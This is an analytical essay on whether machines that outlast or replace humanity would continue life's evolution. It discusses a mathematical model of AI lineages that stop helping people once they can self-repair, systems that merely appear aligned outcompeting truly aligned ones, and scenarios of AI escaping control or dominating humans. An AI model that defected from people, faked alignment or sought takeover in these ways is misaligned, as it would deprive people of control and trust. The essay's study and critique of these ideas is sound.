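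Every past extinction left some species alive. Biologists infer from DNA and the nearly universal genetic code that all known cells descend from the same ancient population. The survivors of each extinction were therefore related to the species that died and already carried much of the same genetic information. Trilobites left no descendants, but crabs and spiders still carry genes that trilobites had. Even the probable change from RNA to DNA as the genetic material took place within this lineage. If machines replaced all living things, they would be the first survivors of an extinction to come from outside it.

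The argument from precedent would be stronger if machines replaced only people. Chimpanzees, mice and yeast would still carry much of the information in human DNA, and our extinction would resemble the loss of any other species. But in that case evolution would continue with or without machines.

The record is also a poor guide to how likely a complete extinction is. If one had happened on Earth, nobody would be here to study it, so we would find an unbroken line of descent no matter how often life had died out on other planets.

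The record of past extinctions is also a poor guide to how fast machines would replace people, because those extinctions had causes such as volcanoes and hunting. *Things usually end slowly*, another forum post, argues from past cases that we should expect slow declines, in contrast to predictions that advanced AI would kill everyone within seconds. Its author admits that applying these cases to human extinction is a stretch.

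### Must competition end in extinction?

Boudry, who doubts that feral AI would be catastrophic, points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. *A response to the Richards et al* quotes a similar argument from an essay that plays down the danger of AI. The essay's writers knew of no case, apart from those involving people, in which one species had driven a less intelligent one extinct. The response largely accepts this account of ecology but argues that the size of the gap in intelligence matters. If people were only slightly more intelligent than rhinos, they probably couldn't threaten rhinos with extinction.

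Predators and parasites depend on their victims, so they often stop short of wiping them out. If lynxes eat mostly hares, a shortage of hares starves the lynxes and gives the hares time to recover. Hunters who can live on deer, fish and berries don't starve when mammoths become scarce, so they can go on killing every mammoth they meet. The parasites of Hawaii's birds similarly had other hosts. The extinction of the large mammals is therefore a more worrying precedent than most cases of parasitism. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* uses the human record as evidence that intelligent agents can cause extinctions.

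Boudry accepts that the large mammals are an exception, but says they were "large and dumb" and faced a uniquely intelligent species. Feral AI would also face the well-behaved systems that he expects to defend us. This is a real difference from the mammoths, which had no allies who could match the hunters. But our safety would then depend on AI systems that are as capable as the feral ones and reliably on our side, and the behaviour of parasites can't show that they will be.

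*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring one another. The claim is about agents that all have power, so we can infer little from it about what happens when one side no longer has much.

People and machines also have reasons not to compete. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* notes that older forms of life often survived after new ones arose, some of them in the guts of animals. People need oxygen and organic food and machines don't, so machines might go to the outer planets and leave the Earth to us. But different needs don't guarantee safety. Cyanobacteria produced oxygen that poisoned other microbes, even though they weren't competing for it.

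### A model of people and AI together

Butler expected kindness from the machines because they would depend on people. Lo and Zhao (2026) model this idea mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. The paper is a draft dated November 2026, and Lo and Zhao disclose that ChatGPT and Claude supplied some of the derivations.

The model contains lineages of AI systems whose members share weights and infrastructure. In each generation, a fraction of a lineage's members are "aligned", which here means only that they spend some of their resources on a service to people. The others are "self-directed" and spend everything on making more copies. Alignment therefore leaves fewer resources for copying. If it makes people richer or more numerous, rival lineages may benefit just as much, so this general benefit would not lead selection to favour the lineage that provided the service.

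Alignment can still spread because it works as insurance. Occasionally a failure hits a whole lineage at once, and its members need repair. If people prefer to repair those that helped them, a lineage with some aligned members recovers better. When people offer repairs but no other rewards, and favour aligned systems at least slightly, the fraction that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

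with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each generation and *c* is the share of resources that alignment costs. People repair an aligned system with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Finally, *a* is the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what people's repairs provide.

Suppose failures have a 5 per cent chance of occurring and alignment lowers fitness by 10 per cent. If people never repair the wrong system and AI can't repair itself, selection favours a lineage in which half the members are aligned. If people repair the right kind only 90 per cent of the time, the aligned share falls to 38 per cent. If AI can also repair itself a fifth as well as people can, the share falls to 14 per cent, and it reaches zero when AI is about a third as good as people at repair. AI can therefore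 stop helping people long before it becomes fully independent.

Even if some AI systems remain aligned, there may be too few of them for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned systems help the human population grow, that self-directed ones make it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common relative to people. If an aligned system does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and these effects can grow without limit, at least a third of systems must be aligned for people to survive in the long run. If only 14 per cent were aligned, the human population would eventually fall towards zero, provided that AI could outgrow it without human help.

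In the main version of the model, AI can't drive people to extinction if it can't repair itself at all. As the number of people falls, they make fewer repairs, failures destroy more of the AI population, and people can recover. This resembles the cycle of lynx and hare populations, and it supports Boudry's point about parasites for as long as AI depends on people for repairs.

Once AI can recover from failures alone, chance can decide whether people flourish or decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at random times. In 52 per cent of them, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. They describe in detail one run in which people flourished after five failures in the first human generation, and another in which people declined after only one. The five failures had slowed the AI population's growth and given people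 time to build up their ability to repair the AI, which made alignment more worthwhile.

The dependence can also weaken without any new technology. If the AI population grows while people can make only a fixed number of repairs, each system will get less help on average and gain less from alignment. People may also stop checking which systems deserve repair, because checking takes effort and people benefit even if they leave it to others. The model treats willingness to check as an inherited trait, which is a strange assumption for something that companies and governments can change within weeks. But the temptation to leave the work to others doesn't depend on inheritance.

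Punishing self-directed systems has limits too. In one example, people reduce the number of copies that such systems can make, but misjudge one system in ten. Aligned systems do best only if the reduction is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, self-directed systems still do better. Above it, systems that merely look aligned do better, because they avoid the penalties that truly aligned ones sometimes receive by mistake.

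Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the failure rate, the cost of alignment and the other quantities. AI couldn't repair itself in any of them, yet selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in just 2.4 per cent. They warn that this figure isn't a probability of survival, since nobody knows the real values. More favourable ranges raised it to 99.7 per cent.

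In a simpler change, people also gave systems, mostly aligned ones, a reward worth 20 per cent of their normal output, and the figure rose from 2.4 to 36.4 per cent. If such rewards fully offset the disadvantage of being aligned, selection favours lineages in which every member is aligned, even if those lineages can repair themselves. But the reward is a share of each system's output, so the total people must provide grows in proportion to the AI population.

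## What would have to carry over for machines to continue life's evolution

Machines that outlasted people could continue life's evolution in one respect and break with it in another, so it helps to separate three kinds of continuity:

- *Continuity of process* means that there is still a population whose members differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them.
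- *Continuity of descent* means that an unbroken chain of parents and offspring leads from living ancestors to the newcomers. At every link, a change in the parent would have changed the offspring.
- *Continuity of information* means that heritable information from before the change still exists afterwards, in a form that something can read and copy.

A lineage can continue after most of its original information is lost. If each singer in a long chain of teachers and pupils replaces 1 per cent of a song, about 37 per cent of the original remains after 100 singers and less than 1 per cent after 500, even though the chain is unbroken. Information can also outlast its lineage, as it would if a botanist recorded an orchid's genome before the last plant died.

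### Human genomes in another medium

In a thought experiment, a computer stores the genome of everyone alive and simulates how each genome builds a body and how the resulting people live and have children. Storage would be easy, because a human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fill 750 megabytes at two bits each. Simulating development would be far harder, because a genome builds a body only with the help of a working cell, which the file does not include.

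If the simulated people inherit genes from two parents and have different numbers of children because of those genes, all three continuities hold. Griesemer would not call this biological reproduction, since no part of anyone's body passes into the computer, but the chain of inheritance is intact. Selection might favour different genes, because a gene that protects against malaria is useless in a simulation without malaria. If nobody runs the files, only the information continues.

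Yudkowsky describes a more drastic change, in which parents have their child's DNA replaced with another material that makes the child healthier, cleverer and happier. He expects that many parents would accept, even though natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes. One reply is that evolution acts on whatever information helps something survive and reproduce, and that a DNA sequence only carries that information. On this view, nothing relevant to evolution is lost if the child can live and have children as well as before.

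Whether that is right depends on where the new material's contents come from. Cells read most genes three letters at a time, and GAA and GAG specify the same amino acid. An engineer could swap one for the other throughout a gene and usually get the same protein. The sequence would change but its effect would not, so the reply is right about this case. But suppose the engineers write the new genes without looking at the parents' genomes. The child may have just as many children, but it would have been exactly the same if its mother had carried a different gene for eye colour. By the test of inheritance, it has inherited nothing from her through its new genes.

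Equal fitness doesn't make up for lost heritable information. A rabbit and a hedgehog that each raise four young are equally fit, but they carry different information. What counts as relevant to reproduction also changes over time. Suppose 5 per cent of people have an allele that makes no difference today but will protect against a disease that appears in a century. An engineer who keeps only what is useful now will discard the allele, leaving everyone vulnerable when the disease appears.

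The reply therefore supports continuity of process in any material, but continuity of information only when engineers translate the old sequence instead of replacing it. The same limit applies when defenders extend the reply to machines, with code in place of genes and hardware in place of bodies.

### Machines trained on human writing

Language models take words, ideas and other units of culture from people, though they aren't made from a human genome. *Cognition spaces* (2026) points out that for most of history these units could exist only in human minds and institutions, so they spread only as far as people were able and willing to understand them. Language models now recombine them on a large scale.

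Machines trained on human writing inherit from people culturally, as pupils inherit from their teachers. If people had written different books, the machines' weights would be different. Whether this makes the machines our descendants depends on whether kinship requires genes. If cultural inheritance is enough, they can be called our descendants, though in a weaker sense than our children, who usually inherit from us both genetically and culturally.

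The information that survives is part of human culture. Writing leaves out much of what people teach one another, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and it contains almost nothing of their DNA except published genomes. Training also keeps only some of the information in the text.

Preserving human culture would not be enough for evolution to continue, because a million machines that all ran on one unchanging file would preserve a great deal of that culture without evolving.

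### Machines trained without human data

A chess program can learn by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The rules fit on a few pages, and nearly everything else it knows comes from its own experience. A population of machines might learn about the world in a similar way, from sensors and experiments.

These machines would still descend from people in a weak sense, because engineers chose their architecture and decided what counts as success. Different choices would have produced different machines. But the information carried over in those choices is tiny compared with what the machines learn for themselves.

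Machines could know the same things we do without having inherited that knowledge from us. A chess program that taught itself the game may settle on an opening that grandmasters also play, but it would have found the same moves if no human had ever played chess. Machines that worked out arithmetic or the laws of physics for themselves would also agree with us. If we hope machines will carry on human knowledge, how they acquire it matters, unless we only care that the knowledge exists.

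### Machines from another planet

If self-copying machines that vary, inherit traits and compete arrived from another star and destroyed all life on Earth, evolution by natural selection would continue. But the machines would have no ancestors here, and they would carry no information from life on Earth unless they recorded some before destroying it.

This case is awkward for the argument from the frequency definition. If we count living things and machines together, the machines' share of heritable information rises from zero to 100 per cent, just as it would if we had built them. By this argument, an invasion by strangers continues evolution in the same sense as a takeover by our own creations. Anyone who accepts only one of these as a continuation must be relying on descent or information, which are not part of the frequency definition.

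A defender could answer that the frequency definition already covers migration. When pale moths fly into a valley of dark ones, the valley's moth population evolves. But the pale moths have different versions of the same genes and can mate with the residents, whereas the machines and the moths share no genes whose frequencies could be measured.

### A single system that never reproduces

Evolution itself could also end. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that unrestrained evolution could eliminate everything people value while still producing complex and intelligent forms. He thinks preventing this might require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government or a superintelligent machine. It needn't stop evolution, because many kinds of creature could keep reproducing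 under its rules.

The extreme case is a singleton, one machine that fills the Earth and allows neither rivals nor offspring. If people built it and trained it on their writing, it would be descended from living things. It could also store every book and the genome of every species, preserving far more information than survived any past extinction. But it couldn't evolve, however much it grew and learned, because it wouldn't be a population.

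*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that units that never reproduce can still undergo Darwinian evolution, if such evolution is a change in the distribution of variation caused by how units fare in their environment. Suppose there are 1,000 machines that can't copy themselves. Half are sturdy, and 99 per cent of those survive each year, while only 90 per cent of the fragile half do. After ten years, about 452 sturdy machines and 174 fragile ones are left, so the sturdy share has risen from 50 to 72 per cent.

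That is selection of a kind, and it would satisfy the frequency definition if we dropped the word "heritable". But it only reduces the initial variety, and it still needs a population, so it can't establish continuity of process for a single machine. It could apply to the machine's parts, though. If the system copies its more successful programs from one region to another and deletes the rest, those programs evolve inside it even though the whole never reproduces.

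Such a system might still be alive. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* observes that many organisms are sterile or past the age of reproduction, and that the theorist Tibor Gánti listed reproduction as a potential criterion of life, not an absolute one. A mule, for example, is alive but contributes nothing to the evolution of mules. A system that filled the Earth could also be alive without contributing to evolution, but while horses and donkeys can produce more mules, nothing would exist to produce another such system.

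| Case | Process | Descent | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genomes stored and run in another medium | Yes, if the simulated people reproduce and selection acts on them | Yes | Yes, the full DNA sequences |
| Machines trained on human writing | Only if something keeps copying them with heritable differences that matter | Yes, through culture | Part of human culture |
| Machines trained without human data | On the same condition | Only through their design | Very little |
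| Machines from another planet | Yes, if they evolve | No | None, unless they record some |
| One system that never reproduces | No, except perhaps among its parts | Yes, if people built and trained it | Possibly a great deal |

### How separate organisms become one

In all these cases, machines replace or outlast living things. People and machines could also merge, much as separate organisms have several times become parts of a larger one during evolution.

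In 1995 Maynard Smith and Szathmáry gave the name "major transitions" to a handful of events in the history of life that increased complexity and changed how organisms store and pass on information. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight of them in almost 4 billion years. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey singles out the transitions that also produced a new kind of individual. The change from RNA to DNA altered how cells stored information, but the origin of animals also created a new kind of individual, because cells that had once reproduced for themselves became parts of a body that reproduces as a whole.

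Biologists call such a transition *fraternal* if the parts are relatives. The cells of an animal, for example, all come from one fertilised egg, so they gain little by competing. The difficulty is evolving a life cycle through which the whole group can reproduce. A transition is *egalitarian* if the partners are unrelated. The cells of plants and animals, for example, come from a partnership between two different microbes. Either partner might gain by reproducing at the other's expense, so the difficulty is aligning their interests and evolving a way for them to be inherited together.

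In both kinds, the combination itself has to reproduce. A farmer and her tractor depend on each other, but they don't produce new pairs of farmer and tractor. Her daughter may take up another career, and a factory will make the next tractor whether or not the farm does well. Dependence alone therefore doesn't make a new individual. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* makes a similar point about thinking: people and AI could become more closely integrated without becoming a new unit of selection. Someone who consults a chatbot before every decision may think very differently as a result, but the two still don't reproduce as a unit.

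### Selection on a pair that can't yet reproduce

This requirement seems circular. Reproduction is complicated, so it presumably evolved by natural selection, but a group can't take part in natural selection until it reproduces. Rainey's answer is *ecological scaffolding*, in which the surroundings supply the reproduction that the group lacks.

He illustrates it with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on two versions of one bacterium, identical except that one glows red and the other green. The researchers put equal numbers of both into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix, which looks yellow, and discarded the rest. They then started two new communities from each survivor, each with a sample of about 100 cells.

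The green bacteria grow slightly faster. When the researchers chose the surviving communities at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds, but when they chose the yellowest communities, the mixture lasted. Selection on the pair overcame selection among the cells, although the bacteria had no way to reproduce as a pair and didn't interact.

Inheritance was poor at first. If a community is exactly half red, a random sample of 100 cells will typically be about 5 percentage points off. A mutation that made red cells stick to green ones would make a community's offspring resemble it more closely, and Rainey predicts that such mutations would eventually spread and make the researchers' help unnecessary. The experiment supports his claim that outside arrangements can start selection on a partnership, but it didn't run long enough to test his expectation that the partnership would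 then sustain itself.

For people, the scaffold would be a social rule that everyone must carry an AI device and that each child's device receives a copy of the algorithms on the parents' devices. Children would then inherit genes and software together. If families with one kind of software raised more children, that software would become more common along with the families' genes. In 2023 Rainey described some transitions of this sort as "imminently realizable", and worried that someone might bring one about maliciously.

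The arrangement is possible, but the timing is a serious problem. Even if families with one kind of software raised 10 per cent more children than the rest, that software would need about 250 years to go from half of the population to 72 per cent. Software goes out of date much faster. If a company sends every device the same update overnight, families no longer differ in their software, and selection cannot act on the pairs. Rainey's transition would require families to keep their own versions of the software for centuries, which is nearly the opposite of how companies now distribute it.

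### Transmissible cancers

The two microbes that merged had long evolved separately, whereas people made AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) therefore asks whether a lineage can produce one of its future partners. He calls a transition *autogenic* if a component that arose within a lineage becomes a regular part of what parents pass to offspring.

Most things that organisms produce remain either part of the organism or tools it uses. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the spare copy may acquire a new function, but it still reproduces only when the cell does. Languages and tools can change which people thrive without combining with those people to form a new organism.

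Transmissible cancers are the clearest exception. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells spread from one animal to another. The dog tumour's cells descend from those of one dog that died long ago, rather than from the dogs they grow in, and they have gone on mutating and undergoing natural selection ever since.

For Rainey, this proves that a new evolving lineage can begin inside an existing organism. It is also a hard case for anyone who thinks that the three continuities are enough. The tumour evolves by natural selection, has an unbroken line of descent from a dog, and still carries a great deal of dog DNA. Hardly anyone would be consoled for the extinction of dogs by the survival of the tumour. (It could not survive them for long in any case, because it needs living dogs to infect.)

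The comparison with AI is limited because a tumour cell starts with all the machinery it needs to divide, while a model's weights need computers that people build. An escaped lineage also may not stay harmful. Rainey cites experiments in which mutant microbes that had exploited a group of cells ended up helping it to reproduce, by dispersing and founding new groups.

### Three routes to a human–AI individual

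Rainey describes three ways in which AI might affect human evolution, and thinks that two of them could produce a new individual.

The route closest to the present involves AI that never reproduces. Rainey describes such systems as having "persistence without descent" and thinks today's language models broadly fit the description. Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, much as Lamarck thought acquired characteristics did. Such systems could also change which people have more children by influencing how people communicate and make decisions, but people would still do all the reproducing. Rainey thinks that even if a government let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI, this would come close to a transition without completing one, because the combination would not produce copies of itself.

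Rainey's description fits a large commercial service that one company keeps updating, but it fits the publicly available models in Hugging Face's family trees less well. Those models have descent even though, as Rainey could point out, they don't reproduce independently. Maize also depends on people to reproduce.

AI systems could instead reproduce and evolve by themselves and then form partnerships with people. This would be an egalitarian transition like the merger of the two microbes, and it would bring the same conflicts of interest. Biological partners often limit such conflicts by punishing cheats or choosing whom to cooperate with. People could try to do the same, as in Lo and Zhao's model of repairs, but only while the AI still needed something from them.

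In the remaining route, children inherit AI from their parents. This requires a stable rule that links each child's system to the parents' systems, but nothing has to enter the child's DNA. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones and set up their children's devices with their own subscriptions and data. He considers this route the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. However, the problem of software updates affects it more than the other routes, because a handed-down phone usually gets the same new software as everyone else's.

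### Businesses as the new individuals

Rainey also suggests that the new individual might be a business rather than a person with a device. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't usually have offspring that resemble them, which was also Yudkowsky's objection.

AI could change that. Suppose a restaurant chain keeps its recipes, accounts, training methods and hiring rules in one AI system. To open a branch, the owners copy the system and let it recruit the staff. A branch whose system is good at raising money for more branches will leave more descendants, each with nearly the same routines even as staff change. The systems would tend to hire and keep people who did what they were told.

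This seems more plausible than selection on families, because a business can found a branch in months while a child takes decades to grow up. It would also avoid the problem of updates if each branch kept its own version of the system and passed it on. But owners would remove the differences between branches if they copied the best methods of each branch to all the others.

### Who would be in charge after a merger

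In a 2025 opinion article, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg compared a merger of people and AI with the origin of complex cells, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because one of the two microbes that merged gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

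Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having made the AI would not protect us, because selection acting on the combined system of people and AI would favour whichever arrangement reproduced best, regardless of where its parts came from. *Cognition spaces* raises the related concern that pairs of people and AI might become a new unit of selection, under pressures increasingly opaque to human values.

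All three continuities could hold after such a merger. People would still exist, with their DNA and much of their culture, and the combined individuals would evolve. But people would have lost much of their freedom, as mitochondria have. Merger therefore avoids the extinction that makes replacement by machines alarming, but it doesn't guarantee that people keep control of their lives. The precedent shows that one partner can become subordinate, though not which one would. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes the idea as still speculative, and Rainey says the same of his analysis.

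### Would evolvable AI be a major transition?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are concerned with competition between AI and humans rather than merger. In the announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". According to the announcement, such AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. The announcement also cites the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects, as evidence that a competitor can do harm without being intelligent.

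Replacing biological life would not by itself make machines a major evolutionary transition. Mammals took over much of the land from the dinosaurs, but they stored their genes in the same way and reproduced as the same kind of individual. Whether evolvable AI would count as a major transition depends on which kind of transition is meant.

If a transition only has to change how heritable information is stored and passed on, the claim is strong. A population of AI systems that evolved without people would have moved heredity from DNA to computer files, which is a larger change of material than the one from RNA to DNA. The inheritance of acquired traits would be less new, because people have long passed on what they learn through culture.

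If a transition also has to produce a new kind of individual, the claim needs more support. A program that copies itself isn't enough, because a bacterium also reproduces as a unit. A new level of individuality would require things that once reproduced separately to start reproducing together. Teams of AI agents, each with a planner, a programmer and a tester, could be an example. If the operators build new teams by copying the best planner from one team and the best tester from another, the agents reproduce but the teams don't. If the operators copy whole teams, and some teams leave more copies than others, selection can act on the team, as it did on the yellow communities of bacteria.

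According to Open Forum, the original paper likens current trends in AI to past transitions. AI systems are becoming larger and more complex, new training methods are reorganising how they process information, and teams of agents are blurring the idea of a single AI. The article argues that similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, and that these trends aren't yet evidence of a major transition. It would count either a new realm of intelligent life or a lasting union of people and machines as a major transition.

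That judgement seems right. Growing complexity is a weak sign, because a company's software can become more complex for decades without reproducing. Better evidence would be AI agents that had lost the ability to reproduce outside their team, as the cells in a dog's ear have lost the ability to found a new dog. Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying seen so far did not evolve, so the transition they describe would first require AI systems to start evolving outside human control. Even then, if programs spread one by one, heredity would have a new material but no higher-level individual would have formed.

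## Whether calling it evolution makes it acceptable or inevitable

If machines replaced people and everyone called the change evolution, someone might conclude that there was nothing to regret or resist, because evolution has always replaced old forms of life with new ones. Someone might also conclude that nobody could have stopped it. Neither conclusion does much to support the other. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't make death welcome, and doctors still postpone it. If nothing could prevent the replacement, resisting it would be pointless, but regretting it would still make sense.

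### Moravec, Lovelock and Sutton on succession

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expects humanity's "own artificial progeny" to usurp it, and he welcomes this. In *Robot* (1999), he calls intelligent machines "children of our minds" because they will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals. If they are our children, we should presumably want them to outdo us.

This argument needs the added premise that kinship with machines gives us a reason to let them replace us. Many parents want their children to surpass them, but children usually take over from parents who are already growing old. These machines would also replace the children people would otherwise have had.

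The shared goals may matter more than the kinship, and further evolution could erode them. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, imagines machines that leave the Earth and keep redesigning themselves, each guided by a constitution that it rarely alters. Machines with more effective constitutions spread and others die out. He expects decency to survive because trustworthy machines will find more partners. But he also expects machines to eat neighbours that fall behind, and a machine that can do this has less need of their trust.

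James Lovelock, the scientist best known for the idea that living things help keep the Earth habitable, named the coming age the "Novacene" in a 2019 book. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book, predicts that "cyborgs" will design and build themselves from today's AI systems. By cyborgs he means self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials. He calls them our offspring, produced by the same evolution that produced us. He told Euronews (2019) that the Novacene would probably be the last era of life on Earth, and he thinks we should be "proud as well as sad" about the end of biological life.

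For Lovelock, what matters is that something understands the universe. He believes that only people have understood it so far and that cyborgs will understand it far better. Anyone who shares his values has a reason to welcome cyborgs, but not to accept the loss of people, since both could exist. To justify that loss, Lovelock would also have to argue that people will hinder the cyborgs' work, or that human lives matter little compared with the cyborgs' discoveries.

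He also reassures readers that cyborgs will need organic life to keep the planet cool, though he says this only of the early stages. He suggests that they may exhibit live humans as we exhibit plants at Kew Gardens. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, people might also end up as pets. If cyborgs found another way to cool the Earth, such as a sunshade in orbit, they would lose this reason to keep us, much as AI in Lo and Zhao's model stops helping people as it gets better at repairing itself.

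Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. AI systems, he says, are designed, and future ones may design their successors without replicating. Sutton regards this shift from replication to design as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe and thinks we should be proud of it.

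Lovelock recommends pride because machines will continue Darwinian evolution, and Sutton because they may leave replication behind. If the end of evolution would be just as good a reason for pride, it is hard to see how its continuation could be what makes the change good.

Sutton has other reasons. He values understanding intelligence well enough to build it, he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and he warns against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. He says that whether we regard AI systems as our offspring is "our choice". Patel answers that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, because a future generation of Nazis would be human and we would still object to giving them power. He adds that a Russian unhappy with the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton grants that change should be voluntary,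 a demanding condition that a replacement most people opposed would fail.

In *The future of AI*, a talk summary, Sutton writes that if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This moves directly from inevitability to approval, but something inevitable can still be harmful. People who live near a fault, for example, strengthen their houses because they expect an earthquake.

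### What the word "evolution" adds

The biologist T. H. Huxley was one of Darwin's best-known defenders, but in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics" he denied that evolution shows people how to live. In a letter the following year, he said he believed that evolution accounts for morality but not that it can serve as an ethical principle, two claims he thought people confused. Cruel impulses evolved just as kind ones did, so their shared origin gives no reason to prefer either.

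Huxley also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best". In his introduction to the published lecture, *Evolution and Ethics* (Huxley, 1894), he explained that the fittest are only those best adapted to current conditions, and that evolution can make living things simpler as well as more complex. In the lecture, he pointed out that if the northern hemisphere froze, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microbes.

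In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define goodness in non-moral terms. He called the attempt the "naturalistic fallacy", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains. If "good" meant "more evolved", it would be pointless to ask whether a more evolved machine was good, yet people can ask this and disagree. Moore criticized Herbert Spencer, who treated more evolved conduct as better. He noticed that Spencer justified this view by appealing to the pleasure such conduct brings.

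Some philosophers reject Moore's theory and identify goodness with something natural, such as happiness. They would still have to find out whether replacing people with machines would increase happiness, and they couldn't determine that by calling the replacement evolution.

If evolution is defined as a change in gene frequencies, calling a change evolution does not make it acceptable or inevitable. Suppose two towns have 1,000 people each. One version of a gene has a frequency of 80 per cent in the eastern town and 20 per cent in the western town, so its frequency in the two together is 50 per cent. A plague then kills everyone in the east and nobody in the west. The frequency falls to 20 per cent, so the combined population has evolved. A vaccine that saved the eastern town would have kept the frequency at 50 per cent and prevented this evolution, but that would be no reason for doctors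 to withhold it.

In one real case, violence and disease killed most of Tasmania's Aboriginal population within a few decades of British settlement. Huxley compared the English colonists there to gardeners who clear the ground of native plants. Gene frequencies on the island changed enormously, but that does not excuse what happened.

A defender can answer that only some evolution is good, such as evolution towards greater intelligence or complexity. The argument then becomes that replacing people with machines would be good because machines would be more intelligent and more intelligence is better. That argument is exactly as strong without any mention of evolution. A single machine that understood everything and never reproduced would satisfy Lovelock's premise without evolving, and spam accounts that understood nothing could still evolve to get better at evading filters.

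Evolution could still help predict what the machines would become. If Bostrom is right that unrestrained evolution could eliminate what people value, people have more reason to worry about machines that evolve than about machines that stay as their designers made them.

### Could artificial minds be our heirs?

Supporters of artificial heirs can point out that adoptive parents love children who don't have their genes, so insisting on heirs with human DNA may look like prejudice. If engineers built a mind that was curious, affectionate and glad to be alive, it would seem arbitrary to disregard its future because of how it was made.

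The comparison with an adopted child assumes that machines, like children, can feel pleasure and pain. They might instead be as unconscious as the machines George Eliot imagined, in which case they would outlast humanity only as a monument does.

People who agree that the machines are conscious can still disagree about whether they are worthy heirs. If machines filled the planet and spent all their time in intense contentment, without learning anything or knowing one another, someone who thinks only happiness matters should regard them as excellent heirs. Someone who also values friendship and discovery would see a terrible loss. Showing that the machines had evolved would not settle the disagreement.

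Part of the case for artificial heirs is that our bodies are faulty. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky complains that our genes rebuild the body without a blueprint. That flaw is a good reason to repair people, perhaps with artificial parts, but a weak reason to replace them with somebody else.

If AI systems have interests of their own, people may owe them something. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that in some contexts we might regard them as citizens. Moravec was less concerned about this in 1993, when he expected voters to keep even very intelligent robots in bondage and argued that engineers could build robots that enjoyed the role. Sutton's view seems more humane, but it supports sharing the world with machines, not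 giving it up to them. Calling machines our heirs doesn't change this, because heirs have to wait for their inheritance and many legal systems bar a murderer from inheriting from the victim.

### Does selection make replacement inevitable?

Natural selection explains which types spread under given conditions, but people can often change the conditions. Suppose half of the bacteria in a hospital resist an antibiotic. If doctors keep using the drug, and resistant bacteria leave 10 per cent more offspring than the others, they make up 99 per cent of the population after 50 generations. If the doctors stop using it, and resistant bacteria leave 5 per cent fewer offspring than the others, their share falls from half to 7 per cent over the same period.

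Huxley's example was a garden. A gardener ends the struggle between plants by giving each one enough space, and improves them by keeping the varieties he prefers, which is how wild kale became cabbage. Huxley thought that houses, drainage and hygiene protect people in a similar way. He also recognised that weeds would overrun the garden without constant work, and that no gardener could grow apples outdoors through an ice age. But a gardener can still grow apples this year, even if he can't control the climate forever.

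One could object that gardeners are part of nature, so whatever they do is evolution at work. Huxley agreed that they are part of nature, but replied that one part of nature can work against another, as the wind strains a bridge that people have built. The philosopher John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, accepted the comparison with gardening but thought that a gardener uses one part of nature to change another and doesn't oppose nature as a whole. On either view, people who restrict machines are as natural as people who build them, so we can't predict which will succeed by appealing to nature.

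Moravec's forecast relies on this kind of control. In *The Age of Robots*, laws, taxes and customers shape the robot companies on Earth, and voters can make the companies build obedience to the law into their machines. The machines that move into space are beyond the control of human voters. In *Mind Children*, he says that people can guide evolution if they choose. When he told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he saw "no alternative but retirement" for people, he was talking about jobs. He proposed redistribution as the remedy, which governments would have to choose.

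### Competition between firms and states

No single authority decides which AI systems the world will build, and Sutton makes this the first step of his argument that succession is inevitable. He then says that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel accepts all four steps.

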